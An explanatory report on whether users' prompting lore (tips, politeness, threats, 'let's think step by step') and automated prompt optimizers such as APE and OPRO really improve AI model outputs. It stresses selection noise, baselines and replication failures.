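# Prompting Lore and Automated Search: How Well Users' Rules for Controlling AI Models Hold Up

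## How lore and search each arrive at a prompt

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives an AI model to get a response. It can be a one-line question, or a page of instructions with worked examples and a document attached. Many products also place a system prompt ahead of the user's message. This contains standing instructions that a developer usually writes and the user rarely sees. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024) uses "prompt engineering" to mean formulating the text that goes into a language model.

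Lore is the large stock of prompting rules that users pass on from experience without a controlled test, such as offering the model a tip, telling it to take a deep breath or telling it that it is an expert. Users arrive at these rules by trying prompts and noticing what seems to help. A prompt optimizer is a program that proposes prompts, scores them on examples and keeps the best. It needs a trustworthy score, but no theory of why a prompt works. Both methods select the best of many attempts, so the apparent success of the prompts they select is partly luck.

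### How a rule forms

The $200 tip traces back to late 2023, when the programmer Theia Vogel joked online about ChatGPT asking for a tip after checking some code. Another user wondered whether a tip would get better answers, and Vogel tried it. According to Mauran's *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, Vogel asked for a piece of code, added a line offering no tip, $20 or $200 for a perfect solution, and repeated this five times. Compared with the plain request, the answers were 2% shorter with no tip, 6% longer for $20 and 11% longer for $200, according to Search Engine Journal.

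Those figures measure length, but Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* called the thread a new study and put accuracy in its headline. Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2024), objected that a longer answer is not necessarily better and proposed a task with a checkable target, an answer of exactly 200 characters.

A second rule arose in the same weeks. Users were complaining that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some suspected that it had learned from its training text the human habit of slowing down in December. Rob Lynch, who worked in software, tested this by writing two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December, and sending the same coding task 477 times under each. The answers averaged 4,298 characters with the May prompt and 4,086 with the December prompt, according to the post that Willison (2023) quoted. A t-test, a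 standard statistical check, put the probability of chance alone producing such a gap below one in four million.

Even so, the researcher Ian Arawjo could not reproduce the result, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, and the computer scientist Matei Zaharia told CIO Dive that the difference was small and could well be chance. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the winter-break idea unproven, but in the same sentence stated as fact that ChatGPT works better if users tell it to take a breath, or that they have no hands.

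Such rules pass from the news into guides and conversation. The twenty Copilot users in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) had learned their prompting habits mostly by trial and error, and some from friends and social media. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026), which draws on advice from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, says that this kind of advice guides how people write a prompt but is not evidence that the prompt works.

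The rules may still be true, but one good answer is very weak evidence for them, because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Lynch's two averages, sample size and t-test imply that the lengths of single answers had a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters, three times the difference between the May and December averages. So even if the December effect was real, a user who compared one answer from each month would have found the May answer longer only about 59 times in 100.

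The same arithmetic casts doubt on the tip's effect. A scatter of 630 characters is about 15% of an answer's length. If Vogel's answers varied that much, the difference between two averages of five answers would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of nearly 10%. The 11% gain with the $200 tip is barely larger than that.

More repetition on the same question would deal with that problem, but it would show little about how the wording performs on other questions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models on many wordings of the same tasks and found that a single wording was rarely the best, or the worst, on every example. The interaction between wording and example made up 54% of the per-example variability on average, so a phrase that helps on one question may hurt on another.

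Selective posting makes prompting lore even less reliable. If ten thousand users each try a phrase once, many will see a striking improvement by chance, and those are the users who post screenshots. Forums therefore collect the instances that are easiest to generalize from. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* cites earlier research in which non-experts generalized too much from individual instances.

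### The optimizer's loop

An optimizer replaces the forum with a procedure. Programs differ a good deal in the details, but the skeleton is this:

1. Propose several candidate prompts. Often a language model writes them, by revising the current prompt after seeing examples that it got wrong.
2. Score each candidate on a development set, meaning the examples that serve to choose or improve a prompt. The score is the target metric, the single number that the optimizer has to raise, such as the share of correct answers.
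3. Keep the best candidate if it beats the current prompt.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Score the winner once on a test set, meaning examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, find the cycle of proposing, scoring and keeping candidates in prompt optimizers, agents that revise their own tools and systems that rewrite programs. They also point out that these systems use the same score to decide what to keep and to show progress in the logs. The final test is outside the cycle, and the cycle can continue without anyone running it.

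The test set guards against the bias that comes from choosing among prompts. This differs from the usual worry in machine learning, that a model memorizes its training data, because here the model stays fixed and only its instructions change, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains. If a researcher compares several prompts on one set of labeled examples and reports the winner's score on that same set, the score reflects both the prompt's quality and any luck that helped it win. That luck, called selection noise, disappears on new examples.

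### How large the luck can be

Suppose that sixty prompts are all equally good. Each would get 66% of questions right in the long run, and an optimizer scores each of them on 100 questions. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{100}} \approx 0.047,$$

or 4.7 percentage points. About two thirds of the sixty scores will fall between 61% and 71%. The top score will be well above that. The largest of sixty independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.3 standard errors above the middle, so the winner will appear to score about 77%, which is 11 points better than it is. On a fresh test set it should drop back to about 66%.

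That calculation assumes independent scores. An optimizer usually tests all its candidates on the same questions, which makes the overstatement smaller, because an easy batch of questions raises every prompt's score and doesn't help any one of them win. If half of the variance in the scores is common to all sixty prompts, the expected overstatement falls from 11 points to about 8.

Hu and Tang's model includes this shared error, and also something that the example leaves out, namely that some prompts really are better than others. Let $s$ be the spread of true quality among $K$ candidates and $e$ the spread of the noise that they do not share. On average the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is

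$$\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws: 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for sixteen, about 2.3 for sixty. Only the fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of that lead is real. If the sixty prompts differed in true quality by as much as the noise, 4.7 points each, the winner would seem to lead the average prompt by 15.5 points and would really lead it by half that. So a search can find something good and still exaggerate how good it is.

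In a study whose design they fixed in advance, Hu and Tang had small Qwen models (an open-weight family from Alibaba) rewrite their own instructions in a loop, four rewrites a round, and checked the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop chose prompts by their scores on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high. Using 256 questions also led to better prompts on a question-sorting task, with real gains 6 to 10 points bigger, but it brought no significant improvement on school arithmetic.

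They also tested a correction that took little extra work, scoring the first and latest prompts on 64 questions the search had not used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain. Establishing an improvement of two or three points takes a few hundred test questions.

### What a fair comparison needs

Besides a test set, a fair comparison of lore and search needs repeated runs, with the same model and baseline prompt for both. The baseline is the plain prompt, without the trick or the optimization, and all gains are measured against it.

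Any method of improving prompts looks better when it starts from a poor one. Hu and Tang gave their loop a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a one-sentence starting instruction. Accuracy on question sorting rose by 37 to 39 points, nearly all of it in the first round of rewriting. They then restarted the loop from a competent instruction, with 16 questions for choosing between prompts. Its score rose by a further 12.5 points, but accuracy on unseen questions fell by 2.2 points. The gain in the first experiment was therefore mostly due to the weakness of the original instruction.

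Lore that reaches academic papers can also come from picking the best prompt by hand without checking it on a separate test set. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) retested five published techniques on six models, using 750 questions hand-picked to be free of mistakes. They found almost no significant gains. One of the original papers, which added emotional pleas to the prompt, had reported a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues found that this figure came from focusing on the best of eleven pleas. Averaged over all eleven, the paper's own results gave an improvement of 2.58%.

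Only one technique, stating the question twice, partly held up. It helped the two Llama 3 models and none of the others, so anyone making a claim about a prompt has to name the model. Vaugrante and colleagues also call for cleaner and larger sets of questions, after finding that the emotional-plea paper was based on only 45 tasks. They reported the dates of their own runs because models behind a public interface can change.

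Researchers need to repeat the search as well as the answers, because an optimizer that starts from a different random seed may end with a different prompt. One successful run, like one successful screenshot, may not repeat. Hu and Tang ran each loop in their main study eight times.

### How much format and wording matter

Luck matters in choosing a prompt because sensible prompts can score quite differently. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) lists punctuation, capital letters, bullet points and the order of examples among its possible causes.

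In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts, such as the separators, spacing and option numbering. For LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. For GPT-3.5, the median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4 points. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another.

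Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, found something similar for single words. When they asked the model OPT 30B whether film reviews were positive, its accuracy averaged 82.3% on prompts with "may" and 66.0% on prompts with "might". Prompt length, word frequency and ambiguity did not generally explain which prompts worked best, which leaves little basis for the general rules that lore offers.

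Some of that sensitivity came from the scoring method, however. Both studies scored a model by the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers, without judging a written reply. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with using a second language model as a judge, across twelve templates. Under probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, which fell to half a point with the judge. Individual answers were less stable than that suggests. When people marked a sample of answers, 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all twelve templates.

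Newer models look steadier on average. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing the right answers, and found average losses of 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1 for GPT-5 and 11.5 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Claude lost only 0.4 points from paraphrases but 6.5 from typos and odd spacing. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 and 9.3 respectively. These figures take the worst variant in each group, so selection noise probably makes the losses look somewhat larger than they are.

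Evidence on how sensitive the latest models are to wording is thin and mixed. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel a model's inventions are, put one creative request to several models in six wordings. Across these wordings, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.80 to 6.57, and that of GPT-6 Astra from 2.13 to 5.07. Each average comes from about ten answers, so much of the variation could be due to chance. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices on 262 reworded decision questions. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that sensitivity has changed form, in that later models may not need carefully crafted examples, but the requested output format or the available tools can still alter what they do.

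A rule may have been right about the model on which someone discovered it and be useless a year later. Before trusting a forum tip or an optimizer's winning prompt, it helps to know whether people claimed it gave better answers or only longer ones. It also helps to know which model they tested it on, what baseline they compared it with, and how many test examples they used that had played no part in choosing the prompt. If the prompt worked, the next question is whether it worked for the reason its promoters gave. If it failed, the question is whether luck or a scoring rule produced the early success. It also matters whether the effect lasted once the model changed.

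## "Let's think step by step"

Of all the rules users have shared, telling a model to reason in steps has the best record. The effect was very large, researchers confirmed it in controlled tests, and the advice seems to have worked for the reason its early users gave. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is now called "chain of thought". Players of a computer game were getting a model to reason this way about two years before the paper that made the phrase famous.

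### Players of AI Dungeon

In 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a language model writes the story, could use the game to reach GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong if it had to answer at once. In July 2020, players and early OpenAI customers discovered that it could solve such problems if they staged a conversation with a fictional character who worked through them step by step, according to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, a reference page on the technique.

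Writing from the period supports this account. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) credits a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who had posted such dialogues from AI Dungeon in 2020, and a blog post by Zachary Robertson. Latitude, the game's maker, had noticed something similar. Its post *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021) reported that one of its researchers had spent the previous summer on language tests where OpenAI had found GPT-3 no better than chance. One test was to judge whether a word such as "carry" means the same thing in two sentences. The post gives no scores, but it says the researcher found that GPT-3 beat chance if it first rephrased the question. Latitude put a line marked "reason" between question and answer in the worked examples, so that GPT-3 wrote its own reason before answering.

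The players relied on the kind of evidence that makes lore unreliable. Robertson (2020), in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, but this took a long guided conversation and two copies of the model, one to pick the next number and one to keep the running total. A reader who pasted a similar opening question into AI Dungeon got nonsense, and Robertson replied that the reader had probably given up too early. Another commenter warned that the examples that spread would be the ones where it was hardest to see how much the human was contributing.

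Reynolds and McDonell wanted to do without the human guide, so they proposed fixed sentences that would start the reasoning on any problem. One was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They demonstrated it by asking GPT-3 for $f(f(3))$ when $f(x) = x \times x$. GPT-3 correctly wrote that $f(3)$ is 9, but then concluded that $f(f(3))$ is 27 instead of 81. They didn't measure how often the sentence helped.

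### Kojima's test

Kojima, Gu and colleagues did measure it in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). Other researchers had recently shown that models solve more problems if the prompt contains a few examples with the reasoning written out. Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with one sentence, which they used for every task. They called this method zero-shot chain of thought ("zero-shot" means without examples).

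The method prompts the model twice. The first prompt gives the question and begins the answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continues the answer. The second prompt contains the first prompt, the model's reasoning, and an ending such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which makes the model state a result that a program can check. The baseline prompt had the question and the ending, with no reasoning in between.

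Most of the tests used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The phrase raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade school problems. Google's PaLM, a much larger model, improved by similar amounts. Eight solved examples without reasoning helped text-davinci-002 less than the phrase did, raising its accuracy to only 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K. Eight examples with reasoning helped more, raising it to 93.0% and 48.7%.

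Some of the reported gains were less solid. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, and the phrase appeared to raise accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. But random guesses should be right about half the time, so a score of 12.8% suggests the baseline prompt was failing to produce usable answers. When Kojima and colleagues used the plainer ending "The answer is", the baseline rose to 53.8% and accuracy with the phrase was 87.8%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on general knowledge, the same change eliminated a 42-point gain. It barely changed the gains on MultiArith and GSM8K.

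The phrase brought little or no improvement on one-step arithmetic problems, and accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. The reasoning on those questions was often sensible, but the model would end by naming several of the options. Small models didn't benefit either.

The most informative part of the study compared sixteen sentences on MultiArith. The nine that invited reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. The other seven were misleading or irrelevant, such as "Don't think. Just feel." and "Abrakadabra!", and none scored above 18.8%, against 17.7% for the baseline. So the exact wording mattered less than whether the sentence led the model to write out its reasoning. "Let's think step by step" scored highest, but the single word "First," was only 1.4 points behind, a gap that could easily be selection noise. Reynolds and McDonell's sentence scored 72.2%,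 so a phrase that gave most of the benefit had been in print for over a year before anyone measured it.

### Why writing the steps helps

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most models do a fixed amount of computation for each token. If the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the model has only one pass through its layers to compute it. Reynolds and McDonell argued that some problems that are too hard to solve in one pass can be solved in smaller steps.

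Writing out the intermediate steps gets around the limit on how much a model can compute in one pass, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes a hundred tokens of working has made a hundred passes before it answers, and it can read its earlier results instead of recomputing them. Gwern describes the written text as a substitute for working memory, which these models otherwise lack.

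The order is important. If the model states its verdict first, Reynolds and McDonell warned, any reasoning that follows can only rationalize it.

Gwern also gives a simple model of the gain. If a problem has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability

$$p^n.$$

With five steps, a model that is 90% reliable on each step solves 59% of problems, and one that is 99% reliable solves 95%. Breaking a problem into easier steps raises $p$, the reliability on each step, so it can greatly increase the share of problems solved. This would explain why small models gained nothing, since they made too many mistakes on each step to get the whole sequence right. It also suggests how reasoning could do harm, because a question that needs only one fact can't be split into steps, and extra writing adds chances to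 go wrong. Kojima and colleagues saw text-davinci-002 reach the right answer to an arithmetic problem, then continue with unnecessary steps and change it to a wrong one.

GPT-3 didn't reason in writing unprompted, even though doing so helped it a lot. Gwern guesses that this is because people seldom show their working in the kind of text GPT-3 learned to imitate, so the most likely continuation of a question was an immediate answer.

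### APE and OPRO

Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically. Later that year, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues introduced a method called the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022). APE prompts a language model with several inputs and their correct outputs to propose instructions that would have produced them. It then scores the instructions on training examples and keeps the best. Having the model rewrite the leading candidates, an optional extra step, added little. APE's instructions matched or outperformed human-written ones on 24 small language tasks. APE also produced a rival to Kojima's phrase that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the purpose is to be sure of getting the right answer.

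Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gave the program a memory of what it had already tried. Their method, Optimization by PROmpting or OPRO, uses one model to write phrases and another, the scorer, to try them out. The writing model receives a prompt with three parts:

- the 20 best phrases so far, each with its score, in order from worst to best
- three sample problems, with a mark showing where the phrase will go
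- a request for a new phrase, different from the old ones, that will score as high as possible

The program sends this prompt eight times at each step, with enough randomness to get different replies. The scorer then tests every new phrase on the same sample of about 260 GSM8K training problems. The program adds the new phrases and their scores to the list and drops the weakest. The prompt doesn't explain what makes a phrase good, so the writing model has to infer it from the list. Listing the best phrases last worked better than the other orders, perhaps because the end of a prompt has more influence on what a model writes.

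The search stops when the model can no longer propose better phrases, or after a maximum number of steps. The default maximum is 200, which allows up to 1,600 phrases. Finally, the scorer tries the best phrases on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

One search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample. By the fourth step it had found "Let's break it down!" (71.3%), and by the sixth "Let's do the math!" (78.2%). "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" came at step 107 and scored 80.2%. The standard error of a score near 80% on 260 problems is about 2.5 points, so the last hundred steps may have brought no real improvement.

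The test scores below are for two Google models, PaLM 2-L and text-bison. Google trained this version of PaLM 2-L only to continue text, but it also trained text-bison to follow instructions.

| Phrase | Origin | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | baseline | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | baseline | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| Let's think step by step. | Kojima and colleagues | 71.8 | 64.4 |
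| Let's work this out in a step by step way … | APE | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | OPRO | 80.2 | – |
| Break this down. | OPRO | 79.9 | – |
| Let's work through this problem step-by-step: | OPRO | – | 68.5 |

People had already found most of the gain without automated search. On PaLM 2-L, the best phrase scores 46.2 points higher than no phrase, and Kojima's sentence achieves 37.8 points of that gain. Even "Let's solve the problem", which doesn't mention steps, achieves more than half.

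OPRO's 8.4-point lead over Kojima's phrase on PaLM 2-L is probably real, though slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues reported the phrase with the highest test score for each pair of models. With 1,319 problems, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so luck can't explain the whole lead. But luck could explain the 0.3-point gap between "Take a deep breath" and "Break this down", so there is no evidence that mentioning a deep breath helped.

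The search achieved much less on text-bison. Yang and colleagues tried four writing models, and only two found a phrase that beat Kojima's. The best phrase, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", means almost the same as Kojima's. But it came after the question, while Kojima's came before it, so some of the 4.1-point gain may be due to the position.

Small changes of wording had large effects on PaLM 2-L. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. Working memory explains why one should ask for steps, but no account of it predicts a 22-point gap between the first and last of these sentences. The exact words still have to come from trial and error, and a program can do far more of that than a person. Results also carry over poorly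 between models. APE's phrase did slightly better than Kojima's on text-bison but 13 points worse on PaLM 2-L.

OPRO looked stronger on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied tasks. Its prompts beat Kojima's phrase by more than 5 points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. But the comparison was uneven, because some of OPRO's prompts explained the task, which "Let's think step by step" does not do. For a task about funny misspellings of film and band names, one prompt included the hint that changing a letter can make a similar-sounding word with a new meaning, with "Schindler's Lost" as an example. A two-sentence description of the task written by a person would have been a fairer comparison.

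"Take a deep breath" then became lore itself, and Semafor's article on the winter-break idea repeated it as fact, without the conditions under which it was found. OPRO found the phrase for PaLM 2-L, on grade school math, and placed it at the beginning of the model's own answer. A ChatGPT user types it into a message to a different model, one trained to follow instructions, and often asks about something other than math. The test score of 80.2% is no evidence that the phrase helps in those cases.

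### Search with weaker models

OPRO depends on a model that can learn from the list of scores, and weaker models seem to be bad at this. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) ran it on GSM8K for 100 steps, with the same kind of model as both writer and scorer. With Google's Gemini-Pro, the search beat "Let's think step by step" by 76.9% to 71.3%. It lost by 5 points with Mistral 7B, by 11 with LLaMA-2-70B, and by 1.5 with LLaMA-2-13B, a gap that could be chance.

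The smallest LLaMA-2 model was an exception, with OPRO winning by 29.8% to 24.3%. Its phrase was "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection to arithmetic. The search settled on the same phrase for LLaMA-2-70B, where it scored 28.0% against 39.4% for Kojima's. Including Kojima's phrase in the search's starting list would probably have avoided the worst of these losses.

The program still required skilled prompting, because someone had to write the request that asks the model for new phrases. Zhang and colleagues tried four versions of that request with LLaMA-2-13B, and the accuracy of the resulting phrases ranged from 10.4% to 31.2%. The Gemini-Pro search also used more than 260,000 tokens and took 21 hours, compared with 4 hours for testing Kojima's phrase.

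### What became of the phrase

Outside mathematics, the phrase began to make results worse. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, found that step-by-step phrases lowered the score of OpenAI's chat model gpt-3.5-turbo on 2,800 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and professional subjects. *Effectiveness of Zero-shot-CoT in Japanese Prompts* (2025) found that the phrase lowered overall MMLU scores for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5 still improved in some subjects, but GPT-4o-mini improved in none when the questions were in English.

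This doesn't contradict the results from 2022, when the phrase had already failed on commonsense questions. Many exam questions test whether the model knows something, and writing more won't supply a missing fact. The phrase may also have helped chat models less because their makers had trained them to give fuller answers. The two Google models fit that explanation. Without any phrase, text-bison scored far higher than PaLM 2-L, and adding Kojima's phrase raised its score by under 8 points, compared with 38 for PaLM 2-L.

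A wider collection of results shows that the average benefit had become small. *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (2025) gathered published scores for leading models and compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct questions. Without worked examples, the median gain from chain-of-thought was 1.3 points, and in at least a quarter of the comparisons it lowered scores. The losses were marked on tasks that involve checking facts or staying faithful to a source. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested 95 models and found that reasoning prompts lowered scores on medical text, although the strongest models lost less. Rewording the prompts for four of the models did not remove the drop, so the particular wording is unlikely to be the cause.

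Reasoning prompts still helped some models in their weaker languages. In *LAG-MMLU* (2025), such prompts raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 54.8% to 60.9% on exam questions in Giriama, a language of Kenya, but lowered it from 88.8% to 87.1% in English. GPT-4o gained about 4 points in Latvian but only 1 in English.

Meanwhile, developers were building the behavior into the models. According to Gwern, it had become standard by 2023 to train models on text with written-out reasoning, which had greatly improved their abilities. Reasoning models go further because they are trained to reason at length before they answer, even when the user doesn't ask them to. "Let's think step by step" asks for something these models already do, so there is little reason to expect much from it. We can't tell how little it helps them from the scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because none of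 those is a reasoning model. But the 61-point gain on MultiArith came from comparing reasoning with an immediate answer, and a reasoning model answers immediately only if someone turns its reasoning off or down, so the phrase may still be useful in that case.

Future models may depend less on written steps. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. In general, recurrent depth means a model can run its internal layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. That would ease the limit that AI Dungeon's players got around in 2020, but it could also leave people with less written reasoning for checking how a model reached its answer.

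## Politeness, threats and expert roles

"Let's think step by step" helped because it led the model to write out its working. Users also follow many rules meant to influence the model socially without changing the task. They say please, promise a tip, make threats, mention that their career is at stake, or tell the model it is an expert.

People often try harder for money, under threat or for someone they like, and a model that learned from human writing might have learned to do the same. A similar argument for expert roles is that experts know more than other people, so a model playing one should make fewer mistakes.

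A language model continues text in the manner of the texts it learned from, so the extra words may only change which of those texts it imitates. This rival explanation doesn't assume that the model has motives or makes an effort. Abel Salinas, a researcher at the University of Southern California, gave an example to Cohen (2024) in *To "Howdy," or Not to "Howdy," That Is the Question*. Greetings are common on question sites such as Quora, so a prompt that opens with "hello" may push the model toward what people on Quora write about the subject.

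If models had something like effort, a bigger tip or a harsher threat should help more, and on most tasks. If the wording only changes what the model imitates, it could help or hurt depending on the model and the question, and it should mostly affect style.

### Tips and emotional appeals

Emotional appeals owe much of their reputation to EmotionPrompt, the 2023 method behind the inflated 115% gain. The method adds a sentence such as "This is very important to my career" to the question. When Vaugrante and colleagues tried it, choosing one of its sentences at random for each question, accuracy rose by about 1%, a difference chance could easily explain. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to answer that question and ignore the task.

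Salinas and Fred Morstatter tested tips soon after Theia Vogel's post about the $200 tip. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), they gave GPT-3.5 and three Llama 2 models 11 tasks that involved labeling text, for example as sarcastic or toxic. They ended prompts with "I won't tip by the way" or with a promise of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response. According to Cohen, none of the offers made a substantial difference to accuracy.

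Other results from the same experiment help explain why users believe in such tricks. Adding a space at the start or end of a prompt changed more than 500 of about 11,000 answers, and adding greetings or thanks had a similar effect. So a user who adds "thank you" and sees a wrong answer become correct may have seen a real effect of the words. But any overall gain in accuracy was marginal, so adding the same words made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

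*Artificial Effort* (2026) compares accuracy with and without an incentive for many pairs of models and tasks. The changes in accuracy are spread about evenly around zero, and a model that gains on one task often loses on another. Having the model play a human didn't change this. The paper concludes that incentive language is "inert" when the participant is a language model.

Tests of emotional prompts don't support the effort explanation either. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) began each question with a short sentence in which the user expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. They tested three main models on six sets of questions, including school math, medical exams and social situations. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On the math problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.0% without any emotion and between 94.6% and 95.4%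 with one. Having the user express "extreme" rather than slight fear or anger made little further difference on the medical questions. Scores on social situations varied more, but no emotion was consistently the best.

Zhao and colleagues then tried a form of search. They trained a small program, EmotionRL, to pick one of the six emotions for each question, using data on which emotions had led to right answers on training questions. On new questions, it matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions in all five sets they tested it on, but the gains were modest.

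This suggests that a program can use an effect that is too irregular for a general rule. But the average emotion is a weak baseline, and the single emotion that did best in training would be a fairer one. The comparison also needs a control without emotion. Sadrieh found that wordings often suit some questions and not others, so a program choosing among six neutral remarks, such as comments about the weather, might have done just as well.

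In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure remarks to prompts for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy on factual questions changed by about 2% at most, but the model's feedback on arguments, math solutions and poems changed more. With encouraging remarks written by GPT-4o mini itself, the feedback was more positive than without them in 61% to 73% of comparisons. With insecure remarks, it was more positive in only 22% to 27%.

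But encouragement written by people had no clear effect. Patel and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to judge which feedback was more positive and ran no significance tests, so the evidence is weak.

There is better evidence that a user's distress can change a model's advice. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) measures how strongly six commercial models endorsed premature decisions in 324 conversations. The average endorsement score was 18.6 when the user was neutral and 31.5 when the user was distressed, a difference that a test of factual accuracy would not have shown. The conversations covered only three scenarios, so the size of the effect could be quite different in others.

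### How rudeness seemed to help

The best-known result on politeness comes from *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), which reported that, contrary to most people's intuition, GPT-4o answered more accurately when insulted.

The researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 multiple-choice questions, with answers, on math, history and science. They put each question in five tones by changing the opening. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one might begin "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no opening. They told GPT-4o to reply with only the letter of its answer and ran the questions ten times in each tone.

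Accuracy rose steadily as prompts became ruder, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 82.2% for neutral ones and 84.8% for very rude ones. Eight of the ten possible pairs of tones differed significantly in a t-test.

But 4 points on a 50-question test is only two questions. The t-tests made the difference look reliable because they compared ten runs over the same questions. GPT-4o answered almost identically each time (its scores with very polite prompts all lay between 80% and 82%), so even a tiny difference could be statistically significant.

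Repeating the same 50 questions shows little about whether rudeness would help on others, so for that purpose the sample size is 50, not 500. If the insults changed the result on only two questions and improved both, there would be about a one in four chance of both changes being improvements even if rudeness had no real effect.

Tone can have a large effect on a model's accuracy on a single question. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, gave GPT-4o 198 PhD-level science questions. They asked each question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". One wording scored 61 percentage points higher on one question, and the other scored 63 points higher on another. With 100 answers per wording, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of much more than 20 points on any of the 198 questions.

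Across all the questions, these effects nearly canceled out. Meincke and colleagues compared the two wordings six times, using two models and three standards for a correct answer. Only one comparison showed a significant difference, with "please" doing better on GPT-4o mini. By the same standard, GPT-4o did better with the other wording, but not significantly. A set of 50 questions can easily include a few more that favor one tone than the other, and a t-test over repeated runs will then show a significant difference between the tones.

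Dobariya and Kumar's (2026) longer follow-up, which keeps the main title *Mind Your Tone*, shows this happening. They first reran the original 50 questions, and GPT-4o now scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 80.4% with neutral ones and 82.6% with very rude ones. Accuracy no longer rose steadily as prompts got ruder, and the lead of very rude prompts over very polite ones had shrunk from 4 points to 0.4.

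The researchers then took 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects, and added two more extreme tones, flattery and threats (such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you"). They tested four models, again with ten runs.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, is the best example of how a short test can mislead. It scored higher with very rude prompts than with neutral ones on the 50 questions (92% versus 84%), but lower on the 570 (67.0% versus 70.9%). The model gave practically the same answers in every run, so repeating the 50 questions would not have revealed the problem. Flattering prompts scored lowest on the larger set, at 60.5%.

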